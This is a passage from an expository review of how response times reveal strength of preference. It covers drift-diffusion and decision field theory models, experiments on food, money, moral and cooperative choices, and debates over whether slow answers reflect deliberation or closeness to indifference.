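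Decision field theory also changes the drift. In Ratcliff's model, the drift stays the same throughout a decision, but in decision field theory it depends on the current preference:

drift = d − k·(current preference).

If k is positive, the push towards A weakens as the preference moves further towards A. Setting k = 0 gives the basic drift-diffusion model.

The difference is clear at long deadlines. With k = 0, a person with any preference at all becomes almost perfectly consistent given enough time. If d = 1, the share of A answers is 84% at T = 1 and 98% at T = 4, and it approaches 100% as T grows. With k = 1 and the same d, the share is 83% at T = 1 and 92% at T = 4, and it stays at 92% however long the deadline. Accuracy does level off like this in recognition memory experiments. Ratcliff reproduced the effect by letting the drift vary between trials, so that on some trials it points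 in the wrong direction and extra time doesn't help. Busemeyer and Townsend proposed fitting a model with both features and testing whether either can be dropped.

On either account, some choice noise remains even after long reflection, so investigators cannot assume that giving annotators enough time will make their near-indifferent choices consistent.

#### Adding a button for "no preference"

Some experimenters let people say they are indifferent. Busemeyer and Townsend model this by supposing that each time the preference passes through the neutral point, the person has a small chance of stopping and reporting indifference. The longer the preference stays near neutral, the more likely the person is to report indifference.

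Suppose that, in the model with barriers three steps away, a person has a 10% chance of reporting indifference each time the counter returns to zero. If each piece of evidence is equally likely to favour A or B, the counter returns to zero twice on average when the person can't report indifference, and the overall chance of an indifference report when they can is about 17%. If nine pieces in ten favour A, the chance is only about 2%. People are therefore more likely to press the indifference button for closer pairs, but in this example a person who is exactly indifferent still chooses A or B five times in six, so not pressing the button is weak evidence of a preference.

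The same mechanism gives another way to find an indifference point, in which the investigator adds money to one of two options and lets the person adjust the amount. In Busemeyer and Townsend's account, the person tests an amount, raises or lowers it after each definite preference, and stops at the first report of indifference. Since that report depends partly on chance, the final amount will vary between attempts even if the person's utilities stay the same.

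### Choosing snacks

In 2010, two food-choice experiments tested the drift-diffusion model on everyday preferences. Food suits this purpose because people already know what they like and can take in a photograph much faster than a page of text. The experimenter can also collect separate ratings of each food and use the rating difference as an independent estimate of the utility difference. Estimating the utility difference from the choices themselves would be circular, because the model has to explain the response times of those same choices.

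Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, asked people to make real choices between two foods under high and low time pressure, and compared four versions of the model. According to the abstract, a seven-parameter version closely fitted the choices and response times in both conditions, and time pressure acted mainly by changing two parameters, the barrier height and the noise in the drift. Mormann, Malmaud and colleagues (2016) is a reissue of the abstract under the first author's later surname.

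The change in the barrier supports the idea that speed depends on caution as well as preference. The foods were the same, but time pressure changed how much evidence people needed before they chose. The close fit is weaker support for the basic model, which needs only a drift for each rating difference, a barrier and a non-decision time. A model with seven parameters can match many patterns of choices and times, so its success doesn't show that the basic model's simple formulas would fit as well.

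Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel also tracked their subjects' eyes. Subjects looked at photographs of two foods for as long as they liked, then pressed a button to choose one. Rangel's *The Role of Attention in Simple Choice* (2017) shows that the probability of choosing the left-hand food rose gradually with its rating advantage, and that response time fell as the gap between the two foods' ratings widened. If rating gap and response time were unrelated, a relation this strong would arise by chance only about three times in 100,000.

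These are the two patterns that the drift-diffusion model predicts, but Krajbich, Armel and Rangel wanted to explain more of the noise. They noticed that people look back and forth between the foods before choosing. In their *attentional* version of the model, the food that a person is not looking at counts for less. While the person looks at A, the drift is proportional to

rating of A − θ × (rating of B),

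where θ is between 0 and 1. While the person looks at B, the drift is proportional to θ × (rating of A) − rating of B. If θ is 1, attention makes no difference and the basic model returns.

Suppose θ is 0.3 and both foods are rated 3. The drift is then 2.1 towards A while the person looks at A, and 2.1 towards B while they look at B. It averages zero if they divide their time equally, but any imbalance favours the food they look at more. If A is rated 4 instead, the drift still favours B on average whenever the person spends less than about 37% of the time looking at A. Chance differences in looking time can therefore lead someone to choose the food they like slightly less, but they rarely override a large preference.

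Krajbich and Rangel (2011), in *Multialternative drift-diffusion model predicts the relationship between visual fixations and choice*, summarize this work as showing that accumulation models describe two-way choices accurately and that visual attention guides the choice. Rangel's slides treat gaze patterns as independent of the choice process. If people look longer at the food they are already leaning towards, gaze is partly a result of their preference, and the model overstates the effect of attention on choice.

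The attentional model also allows a fast choice between two equally liked foods. If a person happens to look almost only at one of them, the drift toward it is strong and steady, and they choose it quickly. They have still weighed the food's merits, however lopsidedly, so the choice is not arbitrary. But an analyst who had only the click and its time would mistake it for a strong preference.

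## 2005 to 2019: finding a person's indifference point from response times

The food experiments used ratings to predict how long each choice would take. Economists wanted to do the reverse and use response times to find a person's indifference point. If people slow down near that point, the offers on which they slow down should show where it is. Before anyone could measure indifference points this way, they had to show that being close to indifference slows people down even after accounting for everything else that does.

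### Closeness and complexity

A person may take a long time to choose between two gambles because they are nearly equal in value or because they are complicated to read. Moffatt (2005), in *Stochastic Choice and the Allocation of Cognitive Effort*, separated these causes using data from a risky-choice experiment. He estimated each subject's attitude to risk from the choices alone and used it to calculate how close that subject was to indifference on each problem. He then used this closeness, the problem's complexity, the money at stake and the subject's experience with the task to explain decision times. Subjects spent significantly more time on problems near their own indifference point. Conte, De Santis and colleagues (2023), in *The determinants of decision time in an ambiguous context*, note that Moffatt's subjects also took longer over more complex pairs.

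Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, studied delayed rewards with a large sample. Across three studies, 712 people answered the same 27 questions, such as whether they would prefer $54 today or $55 in 117 days. Each person had a one-in-six chance of receiving what they had chosen on a randomly drawn question. The analysis assumed that people value an amount x, delayed by D days, at

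x/(1 + kD),

where k is the *discount rate*. A higher k means less patience. At k = 0.01, for example, a reward loses half its value after 100 days.

Chabris and colleagues estimated one discount rate for each study from the choices, calculated the difference in value between the two rewards in each question, and compared it with the question's average response time. After they allowed for practice, this difference explained 54% of the variation in average response time across questions. With separate discount rates for small, medium and large rewards, it explained 70%.

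Averaging over so many people removes most of the noise, so we can learn little from these percentages about how well one person's response time on one question reflects how close they are to indifference. In one of the three studies, the mean response time was 3.4 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.8 seconds, and one answer took 59 seconds.

They also estimated the discount rates from response times alone. The table gives these estimates as the delay at which a reward loses half its value.

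| Study | Estimated from choices | Estimated from times |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight and discounting | 106 days | 89 days |
| Cognitive ability and personality | 167 days | 233 days |
| Web survey | 200 days | 196 days |

The correlation between the choice-based and time-based discount rates was 0.97, but it was computed from only three pairs of numbers. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that high about one time in thirteen. Separate rates for the three reward sizes give nine pairs and a correlation of 0.82. In the second study, the two estimates also differ by several standard errors. Chabris and colleagues took the agreement as evidence that choices and response times have a common source, but did not recommend estimating discount rates from response times. Still, in an earlier version of their paper, the time-based rates predicted choices outside the estimation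 sample almost as well as the choice-based rates did.

### The slowest tenth of a person's answers

In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) used four sets of choices about money to try to find individuals' indifference points, which a discount rate for a whole group does not give.

| Choice | People | Choices each | Time limit | What the analysts estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
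| A sure amount or a 50/50 gamble, with questions that adapted to earlier answers | 61 | 30 | None | Loss aversion |
| A sure amount or a 50/50 gamble, with fixed questions | 39 | 276 | None | Loss aversion |
| $25 today or up to $54 later | 41 | 216 | 3 seconds | Discount rate |
| A fairer or a more selfish division of money with a stranger | 30 | 120 | 10 seconds | Dislike of having less than the stranger, and of having more |

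In each case, a single number is supposed to describe the relevant part of a person's preferences. The division task has two numbers, but each question measures only one of them. Every question has a *break-even value*, the number at which a person would be indifferent. For $25 today or $40 in 30 days, the break-even discount rate is 0.02, because 40/(1 + 30 × 0.02) = 25. Anyone with a lower discount rate should take the $40. Finding a person's number is therefore the same as finding their indifference point on any such offer.

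In all the tasks, people were slowest on average when a question's break-even value matched their own number, as estimated from their choices. Estimating that number from response times alone is harder, because a response time can show how far a person is from indifference but not on which side. Konovalov and Krajbich explain how a further question can help. Suppose Ana and Ben each take 5 seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks, and we don't see their answers. We then raise the delayed amount to $50, and Ana takes 6 seconds while Ben takes 4. The better offer has moved Ana closer to indifference and Ben further away, so Ana probably took the $25 the first time and Ben the $40.

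This works only if nothing but preference strength affects the times. With real data, Konovalov and Krajbich needed many questions, and their most successful method is very simple:

1. Take the slowest 10% of a person's answers.
2. Calculate the break-even value of each of those questions.
3. Average these values.

For the delayed rewards, this means averaging over about 21 questions per person.

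They discarded the fast answers because fast answers are common at any preference strength, while very slow ones occur almost only near indifference. In the drift-diffusion model with a barrier of 1, about 14% of answers take less than 0.3 units of time when the person is exactly indifferent, compared with 33% when the drift is 2. A fast answer is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely under the strong preference. But about 11% of answers take more than 2 units at exact indifference, compared with 0.3% at a drift of 2, so a very slow answer is nearly 40 times as likely from someone who is indifferent.

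A very slow answer could mean either exact indifference or a slight preference, but the method deals with this ambiguity by averaging. If the questions extend well beyond the person's indifference point in both directions, some slow answers will come from offers slightly above that point and others from offers slightly below it, so the errors roughly cancel.

Konovalov and Krajbich also fitted the drift-diffusion model to response times alone, either with the same barrier and non-decision time for everyone or separately for each person. The table gives the correlation between each time-based estimate and the choice-based estimate, excluding the adaptive gambles.

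| | Model with shared settings | Model fitted to each person | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of having less | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Dislike of having more | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Discount rate | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Loss aversion | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.71 means that the time-based estimates account for about half of the variation between people in the choice-based ones, and 0.44 means about a fifth. These are respectable results for a method that doesn't use people's choices. The choice-based estimates also contain errors, so the time-based ones may be somewhat more accurate than the correlations suggest. When Konovalov and Krajbich averaged the break-even values of a random tenth of the questions instead, the results did not meaningfully predict the choice-based estimates.

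The middle column overstates the model's performance because it omits people for whom the fit failed, including 16 of the 39 in the delayed-reward task. Fitting each person separately means estimating four numbers, and one task provided only 48 answers for this. Much of the model's information normally comes from comparing response times for the two possible answers, which is impossible when the analyst ignores the choices.

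### One timed choice

In practice an analyst usually has both the choice and the response time, but perhaps for only one question. The adaptive gambling task provides a test of this case, because all 61 people first chose whether to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50. Someone for whom a dollar lost counts 1.6 times as much as a dollar gained would be indifferent. Forty-four people declined, and their choices alone don't distinguish them from one another.

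Among the people who declined, the quicker ones tended to be more loss-averse, judged by all 30 of their choices, with a rank correlation of 0.43. If the two measures are roughly normal after rescaling, the quicker of two such people drawn at random is the more loss-averse about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was similar among the 17 people who accepted, at 0.41, but a group that small could easily produce it by chance.

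Suppose Ana and Ben had both declined this gamble, Ana in two seconds and Ben in six. Ana's faster response would be weak evidence that she dislikes losses more than Ben does. The evidence would be even weaker if they had been comparing two news summaries instead of reading the same few numbers, because differences in reading speed would affect their response times more.

Timing a few more answers improves the estimate even when the choices are uninformative. For each task, Konovalov and Krajbich selected four to ten of the most extreme questions, which most people answered the same way, and kept only the people who gave the popular answer. The median response time on these questions correlated with the choice-based estimates at 0.50 to 0.84, though each correlation comes from only 19 to 26 people.

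Response times can also help predict unobserved choices. Clithero (2018) used them with the drift-diffusion model to improve predictions of food choices. Suppose someone's drift is 3 when they choose between foods A and B, and 1 when they choose between A and C, with a barrier of 1. If they face each pair five times, there is about an even chance that they choose A all ten times. In that case, the choices give no reason to rank B and C either way. But the choices between A and B take 0.33 time units on average and those between A and C take 0.76, which suggests that C is closer to A in utility than B is. If the same utility scale underlies all three pairs, the drift between C and B is 2 in favour of C, and the person will choose C about 98% of the time.

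### Asking the same question again

A check on all these inferences is to repeat the question. If a person chooses A with probability P and answers afresh each time, two answers to the same pair differ with probability

2P(1 − P).

This reversal rate is 50% at exact indifference, 21% when P is 88%, and about 4% when P is 98%. It measures choice noise relative to the utility difference without assuming anything about barriers or non-decision time. But a repeated pair yields only one yes-or-no result, so an analyst has to combine many pairs or repeat each one many times.

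In two of the tasks that Konovalov and Krajbich analysed, people answered every question twice. They reversed slow answers more often, as expected if slow answers come from near-indifferent choices. In the gambling task, the median time of a first answer was 2.36 seconds if the person later reversed it and 1.40 seconds if they repeated it. In the delayed-reward task, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. The three-second limit on those choices may have narrowed the difference by cutting off the slowest answers.

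Slow answers also fitted a person's overall pattern of choices less well. For each task, Konovalov and Krajbich split each person's answers at that person's median response time and counted how many agreed with the preferences they had estimated for that person. With gambles, 89% of fast answers and 80% of slow ones agreed, compared with 79% and 71% with delayed rewards. Most slow answers still matched the person's estimated preferences, so an analyst who discarded them all as arbitrary would mostly be removing good answers.

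People reversed slow answers more often, even after controlling for the estimated difference in value between the options. The basic drift-diffusion model doesn't predict this. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that the drift may vary between occasions, or that people may start out leaning towards one option. They also point out that any estimate of difficulty is approximate, so some of the extra reversals may come from pairs that were closer in value than estimated.

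#### Unstable moral judgments

Results from repeated questions are less clear when the choices are harder. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions to stop people from recognizing the repeated pairs.

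When a pair was repeated, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. The reversal rate, which is the chance that two answers to the same pair differ, is higher. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ 32% of the time. Even random answers would produce a departure rate below 50%, because the "usual" answer is whichever came up more often. Someone who flipped a coin six times would depart from their more common result 34% of the time on average, so 20% is a good deal of noise.

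People's answers were less stable on pairs that their other answers suggested were close for them, and somewhat less stable on pairs that took them longer. Keswani and colleagues rescaled each person's times from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest. They found that going from 0 to 1 was associated with a drop in stability of about eight percentage points, after controlling for closeness and how many features the person seemed to use. Average times rarely cover the whole range, so the typical effect was smaller.

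Comparing different people gives a different result. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared each person's models across sessions. One group gave unstable answers to the repeated pairs, but their models stayed much the same. In another group, both the answers and the models were unstable, and these people answered faster. The slower group may have been making hard judgments by a fairly constant standard. The faster group may have deliberated less or answered more at random, although everyone in the analysis had passed the attention checks. In either case, a rule that treats quick answers as firm preferences would have been badly wrong about the faster group.

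If a question is repeated on another day, people may also have changed their minds in the meantime, a problem that repeating it in a second block of the same session largely avoids. The models from two sessions agreed a little less the further apart the sessions were, which suggests that some of the instability was a lasting change in what people valued. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system trained on such answers should follow a considered change of view but ignore noise, and that choices alone often don't show which has occurred.

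### How observers read speed

People infer preferences from how quickly others choose. A friend who instantly agrees to see a film seems keener than one who pauses first. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (2021), Gates, Callaway and colleagues tested whether observers reason as if they were working backwards through a drift-diffusion model. Such an observer starts with a rough idea of how strong preferences tend to be, then gives more weight to the utility differences that would make the observed choice and its timing likely.

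In one experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone taking 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between two bowls. They rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen bowl, from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference). The average rating fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second, from roughly 36 at 3 seconds to 19 at 9 seconds. About one in ten observers gave the maximum rating regardless of the timing.

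In another experiment, observers saw someone quickly choose A over B and slowly choose A over C, then predicted the choice between B and C. On average they put the chance of C at 58%, which is in the right direction but cautious. When the earlier choices alone implied the answer, they put the chance of the expected choice at 72% to 75%. Gates and colleagues also found that observers took account of whether the chooser was in a careful or a careless mood, as they should if a careless person has a lower barrier.

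The experiments show that people interpret speed roughly as the model recommends, but not whether their interpretations are accurate, because the videos were staged and there were no real preferences to infer. If observers draw conclusions from speed, choosers also have a reason to manage it. Konovalov and Krajbich note that customers might time their answers strategically to hide how much they want a product, and that a long stay in the voting booth could reveal a dissenter where most voters favour one candidate. Response times are therefore less reliable evidence if people know that someone is using them.

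### What the method needs

Taking the slowest tenth of a person's answers has the advantage of comparing the person only with themselves. Someone who does everything slowly will take longer on every question, but the same questions will still be the slowest. Rankings based on a single timed choice don't adjust for a person's usual speed, so a hasty person looks decisive and a cautious one looks torn.

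People also answer faster as they get used to a task. For this reason, Chabris and colleagues dropped the first two questions and corrected for a steady increase in speed over the rest. The problem is worse when an investigator adapts the questions to earlier answers, which is otherwise an efficient way to approach an indifference point. The later questions are closer to indifference, which should slow people down, but by then practice has made them faster. Konovalov and Krajbich therefore left out the adaptive gambles when they estimated preferences from response times alone.

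Different people may also slow down for different reasons. Conte and colleagues analysed 149 people who each made 256 choices between lotteries with uncertain odds. They sorted these people by the decision rule that best described their choices. The groups took similar amounts of time on average, but different features of the task explained the times in different groups. One formula for turning times into preference strengths may therefore suit some choosers and not others. (This experiment also made people wait five seconds before answering, so any decision they reached sooner left no trace in the data.)

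The slowest-tenth method also needs many answers. It did worst in the task with 48 answers per person, where it had about five slow answers to average, and best in the two tasks with more than 200, although those tasks differed in other ways. Decisions in all the tasks were fairly quick, typically taking one to three seconds, and Konovalov and Krajbich caution that the results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions.

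The questions must also cover a wide enough range. If their break-even discount rates are evenly spaced from 0 to 0.05, the average rate for the slowest tenth of questions cannot exceed 0.0475, however impatient the person is. Estimates for anyone near the edge of the range are also pulled towards the middle, because their slow answers can come from only one side of the indifference point.

Summaries of a news article pose a more basic difficulty because a pair of them has no known break-even value in dollars, days or any other unit. An annotator may compare hundreds of pairs, enough to pick out the slowest tenth, but the analyst would have no values to average for those slow comparisons.

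## 2007 to 2018: does a slow answer show deliberation?

Methods for finding indifference points use a slow answer as a sign that the options are close. Many psychologists and economists have instead treated a slow answer as a sign of reasoning and a fast one as a sign of intuition. If Ben took a minute and a half because the summaries seemed about equal to him, his choice is weak evidence about which is better, but if he was thinking hard, his choice may be more reliable than Ana's.

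### Instinct and calculation

The economist Ariel Rubinstein collected thousands of timed answers through a website where teachers set game-theory problems for their students. In *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, Rubinstein (2007) classified the possible answers as instinctive, cognitive (requiring reasoning), or "reasonless" (close to arbitrary). He proposed that cognitive answers take longer than instinctive ones.

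In one game, 2,029 students chose between a row that could win them 2 points from an anonymous opponent and a row that could win them 1. The median response time was 37 seconds for students who chose the 2-point row and 50 seconds for those who chose the 1-point row. Rubinstein regards the larger prize as the instinctive choice. Choosing the smaller one takes an extra step of reasoning, such as realizing that the opponent will try to avoid the larger loss.

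In his most convincing example, students each choose a number from 0 to 100, trying to match two-thirds of the class's average. Someone who expects an average of 50 should choose 33, and someone who expects everyone else to work that out should choose 22. Students who chose 22 took a median of 157 seconds, while those who chose 20, 21, 23, 24 or 25 took 80 seconds. They had all read the same question, so non-decision time can hardly explain the gap, and there is no obvious reason why students who chose 22 should have been closer to indifference than those who chose 23. The longer times probably reflect reasoning, but this reasoning involves several steps of calculation rather than a comparison of two options.

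Rubinstein's labels are less secure for other problems, such as how to split $100 with a stranger who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. He could not tell in advance whether an equal split or a greedy offer was instinctive, so he used the response times to decide. In his lecture audiences, people who offered half took a median of 43 seconds and those who offered less took 52 to 56, which he took as support for the equal split being instinctive for many of them. He openly calls this reverse engineering. If an answer is labelled instinctive because it was fast, it can't also be used as evidence that instinctive answers are fast.

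David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak applied similar reasoning to cooperation in 2012. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) describe the experiment in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. Each member of a group of four received 40 units of money and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally, so each member received half a unit for every unit anyone contributed. People who decided faster contributed more. Rand and his coauthors took this to suggest that people are intuitively cooperative and become more selfish when they reflect.

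### Making either answer the fast one

Krajbich and colleagues objected that speed depends on how close the options are, which in turn depends on the questions the experimenter asks. They imagine a researcher who wants to know whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon, and who offers better ales than bourbons. To see how misleading this could be, suppose a person in the drift-diffusion model has a barrier of 1 and faces ten pairs with a drift of 2 towards the ale and ten with a drift of 1 towards the bourbon. Their ale choices will take an average of 0.51 units of time and their bourbon choices 0.76. A researcher who offered better bourbons could get the opposite result from the same person, even though that person weighs both drinks in the same way throughout.

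In an experiment by Krajbich and colleagues, 25 people each made 70 choices between a more selfish and a more generous division of money with a stranger. Selfish choices took 2.82 seconds and generous ones 3.10, but people also chose selfishly 64% of the time. The more often a person chose selfishly, the faster their selfish choices were relative to their generous ones, with a correlation of 0.6. People who chose each about equally often showed almost no difference in speed. When Krajbich and colleagues estimated how much each person valued the stranger's money and controlled for the utility difference in each question, they found no significant difference in speed between selfish and generous choices.

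Krajbich and colleagues also analysed the choices of 41 people between $25 today and a larger amount later, data that Konovalov and Krajbich later used to estimate discount rates. Across all 216 questions, people took the immediate money 53% of the time, and immediate and delayed choices did not differ reliably in speed. When Krajbich and colleagues kept only 140 questions in which the immediate money was relatively attractive, immediate choices were significantly faster, taking 1.15 seconds compared with 1.26 for delayed choices. An experimenter who had asked only those questions might have concluded from this difference that impatience is intuitive.

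Finally, they repeated the common-pool experiment with three different returns. Contributing all 40 units cost the contributor a net 28, 20 or 4 units, depending on the return. Each of the 175 people made one decision for each return.

| Paid to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half of people | Slower half of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
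| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half of deciders contributed less than the slower half when cooperation was expensive and more when it was cheap, though the difference in the middle row is not statistically significant. If fast answers revealed a cooperative intuition, the faster half would have contributed more at every cost level. Participants in the 2012 experiment contributed slightly more than half of their money on average, so closeness to indifference alone would predict that larger contributions were faster there.

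These results don't rule out intuition. When the analyst estimates utilities from choices, a quick selfish impulse that affects someone's choices looks the same as placing a low value on the stranger's money. Controlling for the utility difference therefore also controls for part of the impulse. Krajbich and colleagues accept that people may have a general bias towards generosity or selfishness, but they object to inferring it from speed.

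Rubinstein's two-way questions allow a rough test of the closeness account. People who choose the more popular option probably prefer it more strongly, on average, than the others prefer the less popular one, so they should answer faster if the account is right.

| Question | More popular answer | Its median time | Median time of the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to win 2 points or 1 | 2 points (63%) | 37 s | 50 s |
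| $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 (74%) | 20 s | 32 s |
| Accept or reject $10 out of $100 | Accept (63%) | 27 s | 27 s |
| A 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000 | The chance of $4,000 (62%) | 50 s | 36 s |

Only the first two rows fit. In the last row, people who chose the popular lottery took much longer, and Rubinstein suggests that many of those who chose the other lottery did so without reasoning. Closeness evidently isn't the only thing that affects these response times.

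Rand himself came to doubt that slow answers show reflection. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) tried to explain why cooperative people decided faster in some studies and more slowly in others. In three of their own studies, intermediate decisions took longer than both very selfish and very cooperative ones, which they attribute to conflict between the options. If most people in a sample contribute between nothing and half, the slower ones will then look more generous, and if most contribute between half and everything, the slower ones will look more selfish.

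An intermediate contribution need not mean near-indifference, though. Someone may firmly want to give 15 units out of 40 but need time to work out that number. *Cognitive conflict in social dilemmas* cites earlier research in which people who cared only about their own payoff answered faster than both cooperators and competitors. Calculation may explain this too, since those people could ignore the other person's payoffs, which were half of the numbers.

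### Setting the time instead of observing it

Dual-process theories distinguish automatic from deliberate thinking. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) defended these theories against Krajbich and colleagues. Pennycook's group agreed that a fast answer is not necessarily intuitive, but noted that many dual-process theorists had already said so. In the theories the group favours, people start to deliberate when they notice a conflict between their first responses. Conflict slows people in these theories too, but it does so because they switch to deliberate thinking.

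Some of their evidence comes from problems that describe one member of a group of, say, 995 lawyers and 5 engineers. The description fits the stereotype of an engineer, but the numbers make "lawyer" the more likely answer. De Neys and Glumicic found that people who gave the stereotypical answer took about five seconds longer when the numbers contradicted it than when the numbers supported it. In later experiments with less extreme numbers, such as 700 lawyers and 300 engineers, the delay shrank for stereotypical answers, but people who based their answer on the numbers took as long as before.

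The basic drift-diffusion model cannot produce this result. In that model, both answers to a question take equally long on average, so when less extreme numbers change the drift, the times for both answers should change together. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that some people who gave the stereotypical answer never noticed the conflict, and that more people missed it when the numbers were less extreme. But an accumulation model in which drift varies between people might also produce unequal changes in the two times, so the result doesn't establish whether there are two kinds of thinking.

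Rand, Greene and Nowak had also run experiments that controlled how long people had to decide, so difficult choices did not end up in the slow group just because they took longer. Krajbich and colleagues say their critique does not directly address such experiments.

The effect of time pressure is ambiguous in another way, because people who hurry may lower their barriers. As we saw, someone with a drift of 1 who halves the barrier goes against that drift 27% of the time instead of 12%. If the drift is towards keeping the money, hurrying more than doubles how often they cooperate, even though they have no cooperative intuition. If the drift is towards cooperating, hurrying makes them keep the money more often.

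It would be more telling if hurrying turned a person's less common choice into their more common one, because a lower barrier cannot do that on its own. If the same person starts each decision with the evidence already at 0.3 in favour of cooperating, they cooperate 23% of the time with a barrier of 1 and 62% with a barrier of 0.5. Such a reversal would be good evidence of an initial leaning, like that of the customer in decision field theory who initially favours the familiar product. It wouldn't be evidence of a separate intuitive process, because a single accumulation process can start from a biased position.

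Dropping people who miss the deadline would also bring back the original problem, since they are more likely to have found the choice hard. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, reports that Merkel and Lohse found no evidence that fairness is intuitive once they controlled for how difficult each person found the choice. The review advises against drawing firm conclusions yet about social preferences from response times.

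### What being undecided tells the chooser

The drift-diffusion calculations so far have used barriers that stay fixed during a decision. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) asked when a sensible chooser would keep them fixed. Their chooser loses a constant amount of utility per unit of time and stops when more thought is no longer worth that loss.

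Fixed barriers are optimal if the chooser already knows how far apart the options are, but not which is better. Suppose they know that the utility difference d is either 1 or −1, and the evidence stands at 0.5 in favour of A. The odds that A is better are then exp(2 × 0.5), or 2.7 to 1, whether they have been thinking for one unit of time or nine. They learn nothing from the delay itself, so they have as much reason to continue after nine units as after one.

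People usually don't know the size of the difference in advance. Suppose instead that the chooser expects utility differences to vary normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the evidence stands at x after time t, then with unit noise

best estimate of d = x/(1 + t), with standard deviation 1/√(1 + t).

If x is 0.5 after one unit of time, the estimate is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and there is a 49% chance that the preference strength is below 0.5. If x is still 0.5 after nine units, the estimate is 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.32, and that chance is 88%. A chooser who is still undecided can therefore infer that the options are probably close. A mistake would then matter little, and further evidence would barely change such a precise estimate. It makes sense to settle for a smaller and smaller lead, so the barriers eventually fall towards zero. For late decisions,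 their height is roughly proportional to 1/t.

When barriers fall over time, later answers to the same pair are less accurate. The mirror-image argument still applies at each moment, but the odds of choosing the better option now depend on the barrier's height when the person answers. For example, the drift could be 1 and the barrier 2/(1 + t).

| Time of answer | Barrier at that time | Chance that the answer is the better option |
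|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 7 | 0.25 | 62% |

If the barrier had stayed at 1, the chance would be 88% throughout. Falling barriers could therefore be one reason Konovalov and Krajbich found that people reversed slow answers more often, even after controlling for the estimated difference in value.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove the slightly weaker result that accuracy, averaged over many pairs, never rises with response time, provided the pairs are as varied as the chooser expected. Accuracy on one particular pair need not decline steadily, because the optimal barrier need not fall at every moment. Lower average accuracy for slow answers is not enough to show that barriers fall, because fixed barriers would also produce it in a mixture of close and clear pairs.

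They also estimated barriers for individual people. A barrier close to their optimal one described more people than either a fixed barrier or one that falls exponentially, though they had too little data to compare their exact model formally with the exponential one. The theory also assumes that time has a constant cost. If the cost can vary freely during a decision, any barrier shape is optimal for some pattern of costs.

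Response time also depends on how much the chooser expects the options to differ in value. Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches with the same utility difference, because houses vary more in value and there is more to learn. The same response time can therefore indicate different preference strengths in different kinds of decision.

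### Too long on near-equals

Someone with many choices to make and limited time has good reason to move on quickly from pairs that turn out to be close. In the basic model with a barrier of 1, deliberating over a pair whose utilities differ by 0.2 takes about one unit of time and raises the chance of getting the better option from 50%, for a coin flip, to 60%, an average gain of 0.02 in utility. With a difference of 2, deliberating takes about half a unit and raises the chance to 98%, an average gain of 0.96. The gain per unit of time is about 100 times as large for the clear pair.

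*Irrational time allocation in decision-making* (Oud et al., 2016) found that subjects did not respond to incentives to spend their time where choosing the best option mattered most, and that they spent too long on problems where the options offered similar rewards. When the experimenters cut off decisions that were taking too long, subjects allocated their time better.

This is compatible with falling barriers if the barriers fall too slowly. People may also want to choose correctly even when little is at stake. Either way, the inefficiency helps the analyst, because close pairs would stand out much less by their response times if people gave up on them as soon as they suspected that the options were near-equal. A time limit that saves people time also cuts off the very slow answers, which are the best sign of near-indifference.

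### How much thought, and how good

Whether slower choices are better depends on why people took longer. The table applies if people accumulate evidence as the drift-diffusion model describes.

| Why the answer took longer | Evidence considered | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator set a later deadline | More | Higher |
| The person is more cautious | More | Higher |
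| The options are closer | More on average | Lower |
| The early evidence was mixed, and the barrier is fixed | More | The same |
| The early evidence was mixed, and the barrier falls | More | Lower |
| The texts are longer or the person reads slowly | The same | The same |

Fudenberg and colleagues point out that someone who places a high value on their time should answer quickly and make more mistakes. Fast people may therefore be less accurate than slow people, even when each person's own fast answers are more accurate than their slow ones.

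The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three problems designed to reward reflection, each with a tempting wrong answer. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 people on the test and found only a weak correlation between response time and correct answers.

"Fast" is also relative. Myrseth and Wollbrant argue, according to the review of response times in economics, that the faster of two groups may still be slow enough to have deliberated. Rubinstein's students took a median of 37 seconds to make the choice he called instinctive, about twelve times as long as people took to make the generous choices that counted as slow in the money-division experiment.

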